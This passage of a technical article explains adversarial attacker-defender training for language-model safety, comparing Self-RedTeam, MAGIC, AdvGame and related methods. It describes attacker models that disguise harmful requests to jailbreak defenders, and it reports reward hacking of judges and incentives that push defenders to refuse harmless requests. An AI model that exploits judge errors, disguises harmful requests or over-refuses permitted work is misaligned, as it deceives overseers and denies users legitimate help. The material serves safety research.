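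But the attacker has a reason to change that intent. When the seed is harmful and the defender reliably refuses harmful prompts, the attacker loses 2 for a faithful rewrite but nothing for a benign prompt that looks suspicious enough for the defender to refuse. When the seed is benign, a faithful rewrite earns at most 0, but a harmful request that the defender answers would earn 2.

Liu and colleagues therefore add a faithfulness reward. The attacker gains v if the classifier's label for x matches the seed's label and loses v if it doesn't. In the example with the harmful seed, a faithful rewriting now earns −2 + v and the switch to a benign prompt earns −v, so the faithful rewriting earns more only if v is greater than 1. Even then, the reward depends only on the labels. The attacker's instructions tell it to stay on topic, but it would lose no faithfulness reward by replacing a harmful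 request about computer files with a harmful request about something else.

Each role also receives a fixed format reward if a program can separate its output into private reasoning and a public answer, and an equal penalty if not. The starting model does not write this way by default, and without a clear boundary its reasoning could reach the opponent.

With these additions, the players' total rewards no longer sum to zero, since the attacker can gain v without the defender losing anything. Liu and colleagues therefore treat format and faithfulness as rules of the game instead of as part of its payoff. In the ideal version, the players choose only among policies that obey the rules, and the remaining payoff is zero-sum. Nobody can enforce such rules exactly on a neural network, so training approximates them with penalties. This interpretation lets the researchers connect the procedure to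 their equilibrium theorem, which assumes a zero-sum payoff.

### Updating one model in two roles

Training a single model to maximise the sum of both game rewards would achieve nothing, because the sum is always zero. The algorithm instead applies each reward only to the text that the model wrote in that role. Every token (a word or piece of a word) receives an advantage, which determines whether the update makes that token more or less likely:

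advantage = the role's reward − β · (the KL penalty from this token to the end of the text)

The KL penalty, weighted by β = 0.01, measures distance from the starting model. The algorithm then normalises the advantages separately for each role by subtracting that role's average and dividing by its standard deviation.

If the defender refuses nine out of ten harmful prompts, the attacker earns −2 nine times and +2 once, and the defender earns the opposite, ignoring the KL penalty and the added rewards. Without the separation, the algorithm would normalise all 20 rewards together, with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 2. Each failed attack would get an advantage of −1 and the successful one +1. Training would then discourage most of what the attacker wrote and reinforce most of what the defender wrote.

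When the algorithm normalises the attacker's rewards alone, their average is −1.6 and their standard deviation is 1.2. The successful attack now gets an advantage of +3 and each failed one gets −0.33, so the attacker's advantages sum to zero and the rare success stands out. The defender's one failure likewise stands out, with an advantage of −3. Liu and colleagues report that normalising the roles separately was particularly important for good performance.

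The update uses a lightweight variant of the reinforcement-learning algorithm common in RLHF. Each batch mixes text from the attacker and the defender, and the algorithm limits how much a single update can gain by changing a token's probability.

The game rewards don't measure whether an answer is interesting, complete or well written. Liu and colleagues found that training on these rewards alone could make the model worse at open-ended conversation. The KL penalty applies only to text the model writes during the games, so it protects ordinary conversation only indirectly. In their main method, they therefore add supervised training on 30,000 ordinary examples, half from benign WildJailbreak requests and half from HelpSteer3, a general dataset.

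The starting model produces these examples. It first answers a prompt in the usual way. In a new session, it receives the prompt and the answer and writes reasoning that could have led to that answer. The researchers filter out harmful answers and mistaken refusals, then train the model to reproduce the remaining reasoning and answers. Each update combines this supervised signal with the signal from the game, so the model trains on ordinary conversation while it learns to attack and defend.

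### Separate models in MAGIC

Wen and colleagues argue that using one model for both roles pulls the same parameters in different directions, because the roles have opposing objectives. Their method, MAGIC, uses separate models for the attacker and defender. In principle, this conflict isn't inevitable, because the two roles receive different instructions and a model can learn to behave differently under each. But Liu and colleagues saw the roles interfere when their model, playing the attacker, sometimes refused to write harmful attacks.

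Liu and colleagues consider a shared model's reluctance to write attacks a safety benefit, because the model keeps its skill at writing them after release and some reluctance to use it reduces the risk. During training, however, this reluctance gives the defender a weaker opponent to learn from. With separate models, developers can discard the attacker after training, but they have to train two models.

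Even a separate attacker can be hard to train at first, because an ordinary chat model often refuses to rewrite harmful requests. In early experiments with Self-RedTeam, Liu and colleagues avoided this problem by starting from a version of Llama, Meta's open-weight model, without its safety training. Later experiments covered five models from the Llama and Qwen families, including ordinary chat models.

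Wen and colleagues instead train the attacker for its role before the game begins. They take 440 harmful requests from the SorryBench dataset, each with 20 rewritings using different strategies, and use Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to write reasoning that could lead from the original request to each rewriting. They add rewritten versions of 20,000 benign requests and train the attacker to imitate the examples. The defender starts as an ordinary chat model.

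The game then alternates between two phases. In the defender's phase, the attacker stays frozen and writes one prompt for each seed. The defender writes a group of answers to that prompt, and each answer's advantage is

(its reward − the group's average reward) / the group's standard deviation

In the attacker's phase, the defender stays frozen. The attacker writes a group of prompts for each seed, the defender answers each one, and the algorithm compares the attacker's rewards in the same way.

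Comparing answers to the same prompt prevents the defender from getting credit just because a prompt was easy. But if every answer in the group gets the same reward, whether all succeed or all fail, the defender learns nothing from the reward on that prompt. The attacker likewise learns nothing from a seed if all its rewritings of that seed fail equally. An attacker that almost never succeeds would therefore improve slowly, which is another reason to train it before the game starts.

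MAGIC has the same structure as the older routine of attacking a model and then patching it, except that the attacker is a model that keeps learning, so no one has to collect new attacks by hand between rounds. Self-RedTeam trains both roles on the same games at every step instead of alternating between them.

Wen and colleagues use the same two outcome rewards as Self-RedTeam but a different classifier, Qwen3Guard, as the judge. They count answers that Qwen3Guard labels "controversial" as harmful. Only the attacker has to separate its reasoning from its output, because requiring this of the defender reduced the defender's general abilities in their tests.

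The attacker's reward doesn't measure whether a rewritten prompt is faithful to its seed, even though MAGIC uses the seed's label to judge refusals. If the attacker turns a harmful seed into a completely harmless prompt, and both rewards equal 1, a defender that answers helpfully earns 0, while one that refuses earns 2. When the defender answers, the attacker earns more than it would for a harmful prompt that the defender refused, and training pushes the defender to refuse harmless requests. MAGIC therefore has to rely on the attacker's instructions, initial training and KL penalty to keep the rewritings faithful.

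### Two variants from January 2026

*Be Your Own Red Teamer* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also uses a single model for both roles, but it turns a judge's score from 1 to 5 into two rewards that always add up to one and replays cases in which either role did badly. All the training goals are harmful, so a defender that refused everything would earn the highest possible reward.

*TriPlay-RL* (Tan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) trains the attacker, defender and evaluator in turn. The evaluator learns from labels that several other models choose by majority vote. The defender earns −1 for an unsafe answer, 0 for a plain refusal and +1 for an answer that is both safe and helpful, so it always earns more by finding something safe and useful to say than by refusing.

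## Why might the safety game not be zero-sum?

Self-RedTeam and MAGIC both set the attacker's outcome reward to the negative of the defender's, so the attacker is rewarded whenever the defender does badly. Paulus and colleagues object that this rewards the wrong successes, such as getting the defender to write gibberish, which is neither a proper refusal nor a helpful answer. They argue that this makes the attacker's task too easy, and that a defender trained against such an attacker will not be robust.

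### Swapping the criteria

In the AdvGame method, the criterion for judging the defender's answers depends on the seed. If the seed is benign, the more compliant answer is better. If it is harmful, the better answer is the one that deflects better, by engaging with the user and offering safe, related information without providing what they asked for.

For the attacker, Paulus and colleagues swap these criteria instead of reversing the sign. The attacker does well on a harmful seed when the defender complies, and on a benign seed when the defender deflects. In the simplest version, a reply either meets a criterion (1) or doesn't (0), and gibberish meets neither:

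| Seed | Defender's reply | Defender's payoff | Zero-sum attacker's payoff | Swapped attacker's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Helpful answer | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Harmful | Safe deflection | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Harmful | Gibberish | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Benign | Helpful answer | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Benign | Safe deflection | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Benign | Gibberish | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In a zero-sum game, the attacker gets as much reward when the defender produces gibberish as when it gives a harmful answer. If the attacker is instead scored with the criteria for harmful and benign requests swapped, gibberish gets no more reward than a failed attack, so the attacker has to make the defender mistake a harmful request for a benign one, or the reverse.

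### How AdvGame trains the two models

The attacker and defender are separate models. AdvGame also keeps an averaged copy of each, and these copies write all the text used in training. A training step runs as follows:

1. The training program draws a batch of harmful and benign seeds.
2. The attacker's copy writes two prompts for each seed. Its instructions ask for a prompt that gets a harmful seed answered or a benign one refused, without changing the seed's intent.
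3. A judge compares each prompt with its seed and labels it faithful or unfaithful.
4. The defender's copy writes two answers to each faithful prompt, seeing only the prompt.
5. The judge picks the better answer to each prompt, by deflection for harmful seeds and by compliance for benign ones.
6. The judge picks the better prompt for each seed. If only one is faithful, that one wins. If both are, the judge compares the winning answers from step 5, now using the attacker's criterion. If neither is, the program skips the seed.
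7. The program updates both models on the resulting pairs, then updates the averaged copies.

A seed with two faithful prompts produces four answers and three training pairs, two for the defender and one for the attacker. An unfaithful prompt can never beat a faithful one, whatever answer it gets. AdvGame's judge also receives the seed itself, unlike Self-RedTeam's check on labels, so it can detect when an attacker replaces one harmful topic with another.

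Step 6 uses the winning answers, so the attacker trains against a slightly better defender than the current one. Paulus and colleagues took this idea from optimistic algorithms for computing equilibria, a family that also includes the predicted updates of Li, Ju and Shroff.

Each player then has its own loss. With w marking the winner of a pair and l the loser, the losses are

defender: −log σ( β log(π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)) − β log(π(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)) )

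attacker: −log σ( β log(ρ(x_w|s)/ρ_ref(x_w|s)) − β log(ρ(x_l|s)/ρ_ref(x_l|s)) )

This is the DPO loss, applied once to answers and once to prompts. As in online DPO, the models generate new pairs at every step. Neither loss contains a numerical reward, so the judge only has to pick the better of two outputs, which Paulus and colleagues consider more reliable than scoring outputs one at a time.

The defender's loss follows from the same derivation as DPO's, but the attacker's needs approximations. A prompt's value depends on all the answers the defender might give, but the judge evaluates only one per prompt. The derivation averages the judge's preferences as log-odds, while training on sampled verdicts averages them as probabilities. If one prompt beats another with probability 0.99 for half of the possible pairs of answers and 0.3 for the other half, the average probability is about 0.65,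 but averaging the log-odds and converting back gives about 0.87. The derivation also assumes that the defender has already reached its optimum, but training has to use the current defender.

The averaged copies change more smoothly than the models themselves. After each step, the program sets

new average = (1 − γ) · old average + γ · current weights

with γ = 0.95. Taken literally, this gives the newest weights 95% of the average, so the copy would hardly lag behind at all. Paulus and colleagues call γ a decay rate, however, which normally means that the old average keeps the 95%, and the copy then reflects roughly the last 20 steps. The second reading fits better with their finding that removing the average made the defender much less safe. DPO-style losses tolerate training text from a slightly different model, which is why this works. The averaged copies are also the final product of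 training.

Another version of AdvGame replaces DPO with identity preference optimisation (IPO), which doesn't assume the Bradley-Terry model and so allows circular preferences. IPO maximises the probability that an output is preferred to a rival's, so the defender competes with an alternative defender on the same prompts, and the attacker with an alternative attacker on the same seeds. These contests are zero-sum, although the game between attacker and defender is not. In practice, the averaged copy supplies both outputs in each pair, and the main change is to the loss. If h is the winner's gain in log-probability relative to the reference model, minus the loser's gain, the standard IPO loss is (h − 1/(2β))². With β = 0.1, the target for h is 5, so training stops widening the gap once the ratio of the winner's probability to the loser's is about 150 times what it was in the reference model.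 The DPO loss keeps falling however large h becomes, which can lead to over-optimisation.

### How much does gibberish matter?

Attacks that make the defender write gibberish stop working once it has fully adapted, because it can always do better by writing something readable. Changing the attacker's payoff also doesn't alter the ideal defender in the paper's equilibrium. The objection therefore concerns training before the game reaches equilibrium. AdvGame's defender trains on at most tens of thousands of attack prompts, and it may learn little about recognising a disguised request from a prompt that trains it to stay coherent.

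The swapped game differs from a zero-sum one only to the extent that some replies fail both criteria. Suppose the defender answers a harmful seed with probability a, deflects with probability d and writes gibberish with probability g. The zero-sum attacker earns −d and the swapped attacker earns a. Since the three probabilities add up to one,

a = −d + 1 − g

The same relation holds for benign seeds, with a and d exchanged. The swapped payoff is therefore the zero-sum payoff plus a constant, minus a penalty for gibberish. If only answers and deflections are possible, g is zero and the constant doesn't affect either player's best response. The game is then strictly competitive, meaning that whatever is better for one player is worse for the other, and developers could treat it as zero-sum without changing the players' incentives. They could also keep a zero-sum game and add a penalty for prompts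 that draw gibberish, much as Self-RedTeam penalizes unfaithful prompts.

AdvGame's judge uses a finer scale than 0 or 1, but its instructions describe deflection as "the opposite of compliance", so most readable replies get nearly opposite scores for compliance and deflection. A flat refusal is an exception. It rates only 3 to 5 out of 10 as a deflection, because a good deflection engages with the request. If the attacker's judge applies the same scale, the attacker scores higher on a benign seed by provoking a friendly, evasive reply than a flat refusal. A zero-sum attacker would gain about equally from either, which is closer to how the replies affect the user.

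Self-RedTeam's separate labels for harm and refusal already reduce the attacker's incentive to make the defender write gibberish. Its classifier would presumably label gibberish as harmless and as not a refusal. With both rewards set to 1, an attacker with a harmful seed then earns −2 if the defender refuses, 0 if it writes gibberish and 2 if it gives a harmful answer. The attacker's gain over a refusal is therefore half as large for gibberish as for a harmful answer. In general, this fraction is f/(h + f), where h is now the size of the harm reward and f that of the refusal reward, so developers can lower it by raising h. On a benign seed, gibberish earns the attacker −2, the same as a helpful answer. If the classifier instead counts gibberish as a refusal, the attacker earns the same from gibberish as from a real refusal, which is its worst result on a harmful seed but better than a helpful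 answer on a benign one.

The attacker may still prefer gibberish, even though it gains only half as much over a refusal as a harmful answer does, if gibberish is easier to provoke. Suppose one phrasing of a harmful seed draws a harmful answer 20% of the time, another draws gibberish 50% of the time, and the defender refuses otherwise. The Self-RedTeam attacker earns −1.2 on average from the first and −1 from the second, so it should choose the second. With the criteria swapped, the first phrasing earns 0.2 and the second earns 0.

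The defender can also earn the full reward by answering a benign prompt with harmless gibberish, because neither of the two labels measures whether an answer is useful. Only the KL penalty and the added supervised training discourage this.

Attackers may not provoke much gibberish in practice. Liu and colleagues report that their defender ended with a high success rate on refusals, which would be surprising if it often answered harmful prompts with gibberish that the classifier didn't count as refusing. None of AdvGame's reported experiments changes only the attacker's payoff. The closest comparison is between Self-RedTeam and a version of AdvGame in which the judge scores answers one at a time. The main differences are AdvGame's swapped criteria and separate models. With a seven-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, this version of AdvGame gave harmful answers to 22.3% of the disguised harmful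 prompts from WildJailbreak, compared with 41.1% for Self-RedTeam. It did worse on plainly worded requests from HarmBench, another safety benchmark, at 8.4% against 3.8%. The two methods also use different judges, so we can't tell from these figures how much the swap contributed.

*Reflections and Fragments*, by La Malfa and colleagues, describes a later game that handles outcomes differently when neither the attack nor the defence succeeds. The judge labels these attempts "defanged", so the defender doesn't get credit merely because the attacker failed.

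### One model or two

The choice of payoff is independent of whether the players share a model. MAGIC, for example, uses a zero-sum outcome reward with two models. Like Wen and colleagues, Paulus and colleagues worry that the two roles conflict within one set of parameters. They add that sharing parameters could make the attacks easier and less varied, or produce an attacker that refuses to attack.

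Liu and colleagues see a safety benefit in a shared model's reluctance to write attacks, but Paulus and colleagues argue that a model is unsafe as a defender if the right prompt can get it to write them. Using separate models avoids this problem and lets each player start from a suitable model. When the ordinary Llama model refused to write attacks, Paulus and colleagues built the attacker from a version without safety guardrails and kept the ordinary one as the defender.

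The main argument for sharing one model between attacker and defender is that it saves memory and computation. Liu and colleagues found that self-play took 44% to 48% longer than training a defender alone on fixed attacks and needed no extra GPU memory. Training a second full-size model would require memory for its weights and for the calculations that update them. AdvGame's training runs could take up to 48 hours on 16 high-end GPUs, half generating text and half updating the models. This is many times the computation Self-RedTeam used, though AdvGame's larger judges and longer training account for some of the difference. Wang and colleagues also argue for sharing on the grounds that optimising both roles in a single loop makes learning more adaptive and stable.

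La Malfa, La Malfa and colleagues (2026), in *The Attacker in the Mirror*, put the supposed conflict into mathematical form. With shared parameters, the combined update from one prompt and answer points in the direction

r(x,y) · ( ∇log π(y|x) − ∇log ρ(x|s) )

where r is the defender's reward and ∇ marks the change in parameters that most increases the quantity after it. When the defender succeeds, r is positive, and the update makes the answer more likely and the attack less likely. When the attack succeeds, the update makes the attack more likely and the harmful answer less likely. La Malfa and colleagues argue that these changes collide, leaving a model that is mediocre in both roles and an attacker that puts little pressure on the defender.

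Some of this would also happen with two models, since any attacker trained on its results learns to avoid prompts that fail. Sharing parameters adds a side effect, because updating one role also changes the other. To a first approximation, a small update to the defender changes the model's skill at attacking in proportion to the inner product of the two roles' gradients. This number is zero if the roles have separate parameters. If they share parameters, it may be negative, so that learning to defend makes the model worse at attacking, or positive, for instance if learning to recognise disguised requests helps the model write them. The approximation doesn't determine the sign, and it leaves out the separate role instructions, which may reduce the conflict.

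La Malfa and colleagues propose a compromise called Anchored Bipolicy Self-Play. They freeze one base model and give each role an adapter, a small set of trainable parameters that adjusts the frozen weights. The adapters use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which represents the change to a large matrix as the product of two thin ones. A rank-16 adapter for a 4,000-by-4,000 matrix has 128,000 trainable numbers, compared with 16 million in the full matrix. For the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, the largest version added about 250 million parameters, or 1.8% of the total, and trained in five hours on three graphics processors. The rest of the setup largely follows Self-RedTeam.

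The benefit to the defender depended on model size. La Malfa and colleagues compared the adapters with Self-RedTeam on seven measures of resistance to harmful requests. With three billion parameters, the adapters did better on all seven. With seven billion, each method did better on three, and they tied on one. With 14 billion, Self-RedTeam did better on five. For example, on disguised HarmBench requests, the attack success rate with the smallest model was 8.8% for the adapters and 15.6% for Self-RedTeam. With the largest model, it was 9.3% for the adapters and 5.6% for Self-RedTeam.

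This pattern may arise because larger models have enough capacity to keep the roles apart. Another possible explanation is that full retraining damages small models. Self-RedTeam lowered the smallest model's average score on reasoning tests from 74.5% to 67.1%, while the adapters left it at 73.8%. The two methods differ both in whether the roles share parameters and in how many parameters are trained, so comparing them can't separate the two explanations. Training both roles with the same adapter would help distinguish them.

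The evidence that sharing weakens the attacker is clearer. La Malfa and colleagues had the trained attackers rewrite 100 harmful requests and tested the rewrites on the original Qwen models. Self-RedTeam's attackers succeeded 18% of the time at three billion parameters and 9% at seven billion, compared with 35% and 24% for attackers with their own adapters. Yet at seven billion parameters the defenders performed about equally well, so a much stronger attacker didn't reliably produce a stronger defender.

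Some runs with adapters also collapsed into nonsense, typically a long string of exclamation marks. La Malfa and colleagues attribute this to instability in adapter training. A zero-sum game can therefore produce gibberish even without evidence that the attacker was trying to provoke it, and replacing the attacker's criteria might not prevent it.

However, OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) reports stable training with separate models, in which an attacker learns at the same time as a varied collection of defenders. One shared model could not provide that variety. According to *Reflections and Fragments*, OpenAI then used this attacker in training GPT-5.6.

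### A second model that helps

In all of these games, the second model gains when the first one fails. In *The Alignment Waltz*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) instead reward the second model for helping. Their method, WaltzRL, trains a conversation agent, which answers the user, together with a feedback agent, which reads the answer and can suggest improvements. The conversation agent then revises its answer.

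The feedback agent's reward depends on how much the revision improves the answer. In a simple version, an answer scores 1 if it is safe and doesn't refuse needlessly, and 0 otherwise, and the feedback agent earns

score of the revised answer − score of the original answer

The adviser gets a reward of 1 if its advice turns a harmful answer into a safe one or a needless refusal into a useful answer. It gets 0 if the score stays the same and -1 if its advice spoils a good answer. Advice that led to gibberish would never get a positive reward, provided gibberish is scored as a failure.

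Paulus and colleagues describe WaltzRL as a collaborative game, in contrast to their own non-cooperative one. WaltzRL is also non-cooperative in the formal sense, since nothing binds its agents to an agreement. It differs from their game in that both agents can gain from the same outcome.

The feedback agent doesn't search for new attacks, so the conversation agent sees only the kinds of prompt that developers put into the training data. Unlike an attacker, however, the feedback agent stays in use after release and can correct a bad answer to an unfamiliar prompt if it recognises the problem. This requires running a second model alongside the first, although the conversation agent needs to revise only the answers that the feedback agent flags. The two approaches can be combined, since an attacker like AdvGame's could supply the prompts on which the two agents train.

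## What does the reward model do when two players depend on it?

In standard RLHF, one policy trains against a reward model that stands in for human preference. In an attacker-defender game, the reward model's outputs set the payoffs of both players.

When an attacker and a defender both depend on the reward model, different errors in its scores matter. A policy in standard RLHF gains from bad answers that score too high, but has no incentive to find good answers that score too low. A zero-sum attacker does have that incentive, because it gets the same reward when the reward model mistakes a safe answer for a harmful one as it does for a real failure.

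Suppose the defender's answers are always safe, but the judge wrongly labels 2% of them as harmful on most prompts and 50% on prompts that mention medication. If the attacker earns 1 for a "harmful" label and −1 otherwise, it averages −0.96 on most prompts and 0 on those that mention medication. It should therefore mention medication whenever the seed allows it. In RLHF, the error would affect only the few prompts in D that mention medication. In the game, it could affect a large share of the training, and the defender would learn to avoid good answers. A bonus for varied prompts, like the one Zheng and colleagues give their attacker, works against this concentration because it depends only on the prompts, not on the judge's labels.

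The defender can also exploit the reward model's errors, for instance by finding wording that makes a harmful answer look harmless. In a zero-sum game, no single error can benefit both players, but AdvGame's payoffs make this possible. On a harmful seed, the attacker is rewarded when the defender complies and the defender is rewarded for deflecting, so both could gain from an answer that the judge scores too highly for compliance and for deflection.

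### Deciding which attacks count

An RLHF reward model only has to evaluate answers. In a game, the judge also has to evaluate prompts, since an attacker could otherwise win by changing the question. For example, when Liu and colleagues trained an attacker alone against a fixed defender, the attacker's faithfulness to the seeds fell to about 60%.

The test for a faithful rewrite depends on whether the seed prompt is harmful or benign. Paulus and colleagues instruct AdvGame's attacker to rewrite a harmful seed so that any answer to the new prompt also answers the original. The rewrite can therefore ask for more than the original but not less, which stops the attacker from removing the harm. For benign seeds they reverse the condition, so that any answer to the original also answers the rewrite. This lets the attacker ask for less than the original but stops it from adding a harmful request.

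AdvGame depends heavily on this check because the judge later compares the defender's answers using the seed, which the defender never saw, and doesn't receive the rewritten prompt. The comparison works only if the seed and the rewritten prompt are requests for the same thing. If the attacker has changed the subject, a helpful answer to the rewritten prompt will look irrelevant.

Self-RedTeam has the opposite problem. Its classifier labels the rewritten prompt without seeing the seed, so a good enough disguise can fool the referee along with the defender. With both outcome rewards set to 1, the defender then earns the following on a harmful prompt:

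| Defender's response | Classifier labels the prompt harmful | Classifier labels the prompt benign |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses | +2 | 0 |
| Gives an answer that the classifier labels harmful | −2 | 0 |
| Gives an answer that the classifier labels harmless | 0 | +2 |

When the classifier mistakes a harmful prompt for a benign one, the defender earns no more for refusing than for giving a harmful answer that the classifier catches. If the classifier also misses the harm in the answer, the defender earns the maximum reward for complying.

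The attacker has some reason to avoid such prompts, because it loses the faithfulness reward when the label doesn't match the seed. But training then favours disguises that fool the defender but not the classifier. AdvGame's judge, which is given both versions, can still reject a valid attack by mistake. The defender then never receives the attack, and the attacker learns to write fewer like it. In both methods, the judge's ability limits how subtle the attacks can become.

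### Telling a good refusal from a bad one

Self-RedTeam's classifier only checks whether an answer is a refusal. AdvGame's judge rates how well an answer deflects, on a scale from 0 to 10. In one of the worked examples in the judge's instructions, a user asks for a chocolate cake recipe. An answer with exact quantities and baking time scores 0, while one that describes cakes in general terms but includes a rough oven temperature scores 6.

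The cake recipe example is deliberately harmless. The judge is instructed to ignore whether a request is dangerous and to score only how far the answer avoids fulfilling it. The same criterion can therefore also be used for benign seeds, where it is the attacker who wants a deflection. In another example, about explosives, a reply that declines to give instructions, explains the general science and offers to discuss fireworks displays gets a 9. A warning against drinking household chemicals gets a 0 because, although safe, it has nothing to do with the question.

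In AdvGame, the labels in the training dataset determine which requests count as harmful, not the judge. If someone has labelled a reasonable request as harmful, training with a perfectly accurate judge will still teach the defender to deflect it.

In each set of AdvGame experiments, one language model does all the judging, with different instructions for each task. Paulus and colleagues used a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model for their Qwen experiments and a 70-billion-parameter Llama model without safety guardrails for their Llama experiments. Using one judge is convenient, but the checks are not independent. A phrase that causes an error when the judge assesses faithfulness may also cause one when it compares the answers.

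### Comparing answers or scoring them one at a time

Paulus and colleagues tested whether AdvGame's judge works better when it is given two answers together. In the alternative version, the judge scored each answer in a separate call, and the training program treated the higher-scoring one as the winner. Both runs used the same DPO-style loss and started from the seven-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. GPT-4o, which was not used in training, assessed how harmful both trained models' answers were.

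| Measure | Judge compares two answers | Judge scores one answer at a time |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success, HarmBench | 4.7% | 14.1% |
| Attack success, WildJailbreak | 8.5% | 30.8% |
| Attack success, DAN | 10.3% | 20.7% |
| Score on Arena-Hard, a test of general helpfulness | 61.3 | 56.3 |
| Score on IFBench, a test of following instructions | 30.7 | 29.2 |

DAN is a benchmark of jailbreak prompts that researchers collected from real users. Training with the judge that compared answers produced a model that was safer on all three safety benchmarks and slightly more useful.

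Both kinds of judge give numerical scores, but the comparing judge reads both answers before scoring either. This helps if the judge's strictness varies between calls. Suppose one answer deserves one point more than another, strictness varies with a standard deviation of two points, and the judge's reading of each answer adds an independent error with a standard deviation of half a point. If all the errors are normally distributed, a judge that scores the answers in separate calls ranks the wrong one first about 37% of the time. In a single call, the judge is equally strict with both answers, so strictness doesn't affect their order and the judge gets it wrong only about 8% of the time.

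Paulus and colleagues favour a different explanation, reward hacking, in which the models learned to exploit the judge's errors instead of doing what the developers wanted. The single-answer run looked better during training because its attacker and defender both received higher rewards on validation prompts than their counterparts in the other run. Paulus and colleagues point out that this comparison is misleading, because a different judge produced the rewards in each run.

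Oddly, though, both players' scores were higher. Compliance and deflection are nearly opposites for readable answers, so one player's score should usually fall when the other's rises. The models may have found answers that a judge reading them in isolation rated highly on both criteria. But a more lenient judge would also raise both curves, and so might an attacker that produced fewer unfaithful prompts. The benchmark results show that single-answer judging worked worse in this experiment, but not whether exploitation or ordinary noise was responsible. Having one judge score both runs throughout would help distinguish between these explanations.

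When Paulus and colleagues replaced the 32-billion-parameter judge with a 7-billion-parameter one, rewards during training rose. They interpret this as a possible sign that the models were exploiting a weaker judge. The two sets of rewards again come from different judges, so they may not be directly comparable.

Paulus and colleagues also tried comparison in the version of AdvGame that trains on numerical rewards, after converting the comparisons into scores. The defender became safer but noticeably less useful, and they chose the single-answer version for their main results with that algorithm. They say they don't claim that comparison is always better, and that better reward models might partly solve the problem. Comparison also doesn't correct a consistent bias. A judge that scores polite answers higher regardless of content will still favor them when it sees two answers side by side.

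### Do the gains depend on the judge?

Liu and colleagues trained Self-RedTeam on WildGuard's verdicts and also used WildGuard in their evaluation. The defender could therefore have learned what WildGuard accepts without becoming much safer, but they offer three kinds of evidence against this possibility.

They retrained the seven-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model with a classifier from another family, Qwen3Guard, and kept WildGuard for the evaluation. Of the 11 measures, 8 improved. Attack success on WildJailbreak, for instance, fell from 48.9% to 44.1%. The results should have got worse if the earlier gains had come from overfitting to WildGuard. One measure stayed the same, and the two that declined both concerned compliance with benign requests, so the model may have improved partly by becoming slightly more cautious.

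They also tested the Qwen models against three automated attack methods, with other judges deciding whether the attacks succeeded. HarmBench's classifier scored two of the methods and GPT-4o scored the third. Self-RedTeam lowered the attack success rate in every case.

Finally, they point to improvements on XSTest, StrongREJECT, DAN and OR-Bench, which they describe as scored against predefined labels rather than by a safety classifier. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because a label can establish that a prompt is harmful but not whether the model refused it. According to the paper's general description of its safety tests, a harmfulness or refusal classifier judges the answers. Also, not every model improved on all four benchmarks. The Llama model's share of safe responses on StrongREJECT fell from 97.1% to 95.8%.

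Paulus and colleagues unintentionally supply another check. They ran the Qwen model that Liu and colleagues had released through their own tests, with GPT-4o as the judge. These are the attack success rates that each team reports for the seven-billion-parameter model before and after Self-RedTeam training:

| Benchmark | Liu and colleagues, before | Liu and colleagues, after | Paulus and colleagues, before | Paulus and colleagues, after |
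|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildJailbreak | 86.4% | 48.9% | 69.6% | 41.1% |
| HarmBench, disguised requests | 27.8% | 16.1% | 31.6% | 16.8% |
| DAN | 39.0% | 22.2% | 36.3% | 36.3% |

On WildJailbreak, the teams disagree about how unsafe the original model was, but both find that training removed just over 40% of the successful attacks. Their HarmBench results are also close. On DAN, however, Liu and colleagues report a large improvement and Paulus and colleagues find none, even though DAN is one of the benchmarks where the choice of judge was not supposed to matter. The size of a safety gain clearly depends on who measures it and how, but the judge may not be the cause of this difference, since the teams' test settings may also have differed and Liu and colleagues report averages over three training runs.

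None of these comparisons can reveal an error that all the judges make. Language models learn from overlapping text, and WildGuard, Qwen3Guard and GPT-4o might all classify a harmful answer as harmless if its style is unusual. Training would then reward the defender for such answers, and every judge would score it as safer. A majority vote among several models, which TriPlay-RL uses to train its evaluator, doesn't help if most of them make the same error.

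Agreement between judges is a poor guarantee of accuracy. In *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?*, Formenti, Agrawal and Garg (2026) trained five preference models on separate sets of prompts. They then tested the models' average prediction on new comparisons, using a language model as a substitute for human preference. The average picked the wrong answer 24.3% of the time overall, 40.6% in the tenth of comparisons where the models disagreed most, and 8% in the tenth where they agreed most. These figures imply that about five in six errors lay outside the most disputed tenth, so looking for disagreement misses most of a judge's mistakes. Detecting the rest would require human readers, or some other standard that doesn't share the models' errors.

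### When the reward model is a player

The judges in Self-RedTeam and AdvGame stay fixed during training, so both players can exploit any error in them until training ends. An obvious remedy is to train the judge as well, which makes it a player with its own objective.

In STA-RLHF, a 2024 method described in a survey by Cai and colleagues, the language model leads a Stackelberg game and the reward model follows. Each pursues the same objective as in RLHF. Finding an equilibrium takes a nested search, because evaluating a change to the policy requires working out how the reward model would respond. A related method, SPAC, keeps the same roles but updates both players at the same pace, which makes it more practical.

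Ordinary RLHF with repeated retraining of the reward model ignores this response. Write θ for the policy's parameters, φ for the reward model's, and J for the policy's objective. If φ depends on θ, the chain rule gives

dJ/dθ = ∂J/∂θ + (∂J/∂φ) · (dφ/dθ)

The first term is the usual policy gradient. The second measures how the policy's answers will change the reward model and how that change will affect the policy's reward. According to *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, standard iterative RLHF drops the second term, which causes what the paper calls alignment collapse. Restoring the term carries its own risk, because the policy could use it to steer the reward model towards inflated scores.

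*Adversarial Preference Optimization* (2023) sets the two players directly against each other. It addresses a practical problem: as the policy changes, its answers become less like those on which people trained the reward model, and the scores become less reliable. The usual solution is to pay people to compare the new answers. The adversarial method instead uses a set of "golden" answers that people have written or approved, and solves

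min over r, max over π: E[ r(x,y) ] − E[ r(x,y_gold) ]

where y comes from the policy and y_gold from the golden set. The policy tries to raise its own scores. The reward model tries to widen the gap between the golden answers and the policy's. The idea comes from generative adversarial networks, in which one network produces imitations and another learns to tell them from real examples.

Without further limits, the reward model could learn to tell the two sources apart and no longer predict what people prefer. The method therefore requires it to keep predicting the original human comparisons, and places the usual KL limit on the policy. In practice, the players take turns. The reward model trains on the human comparisons and on pairs in which the golden answer always counts as the winner. The policy then trains against the updated scores.

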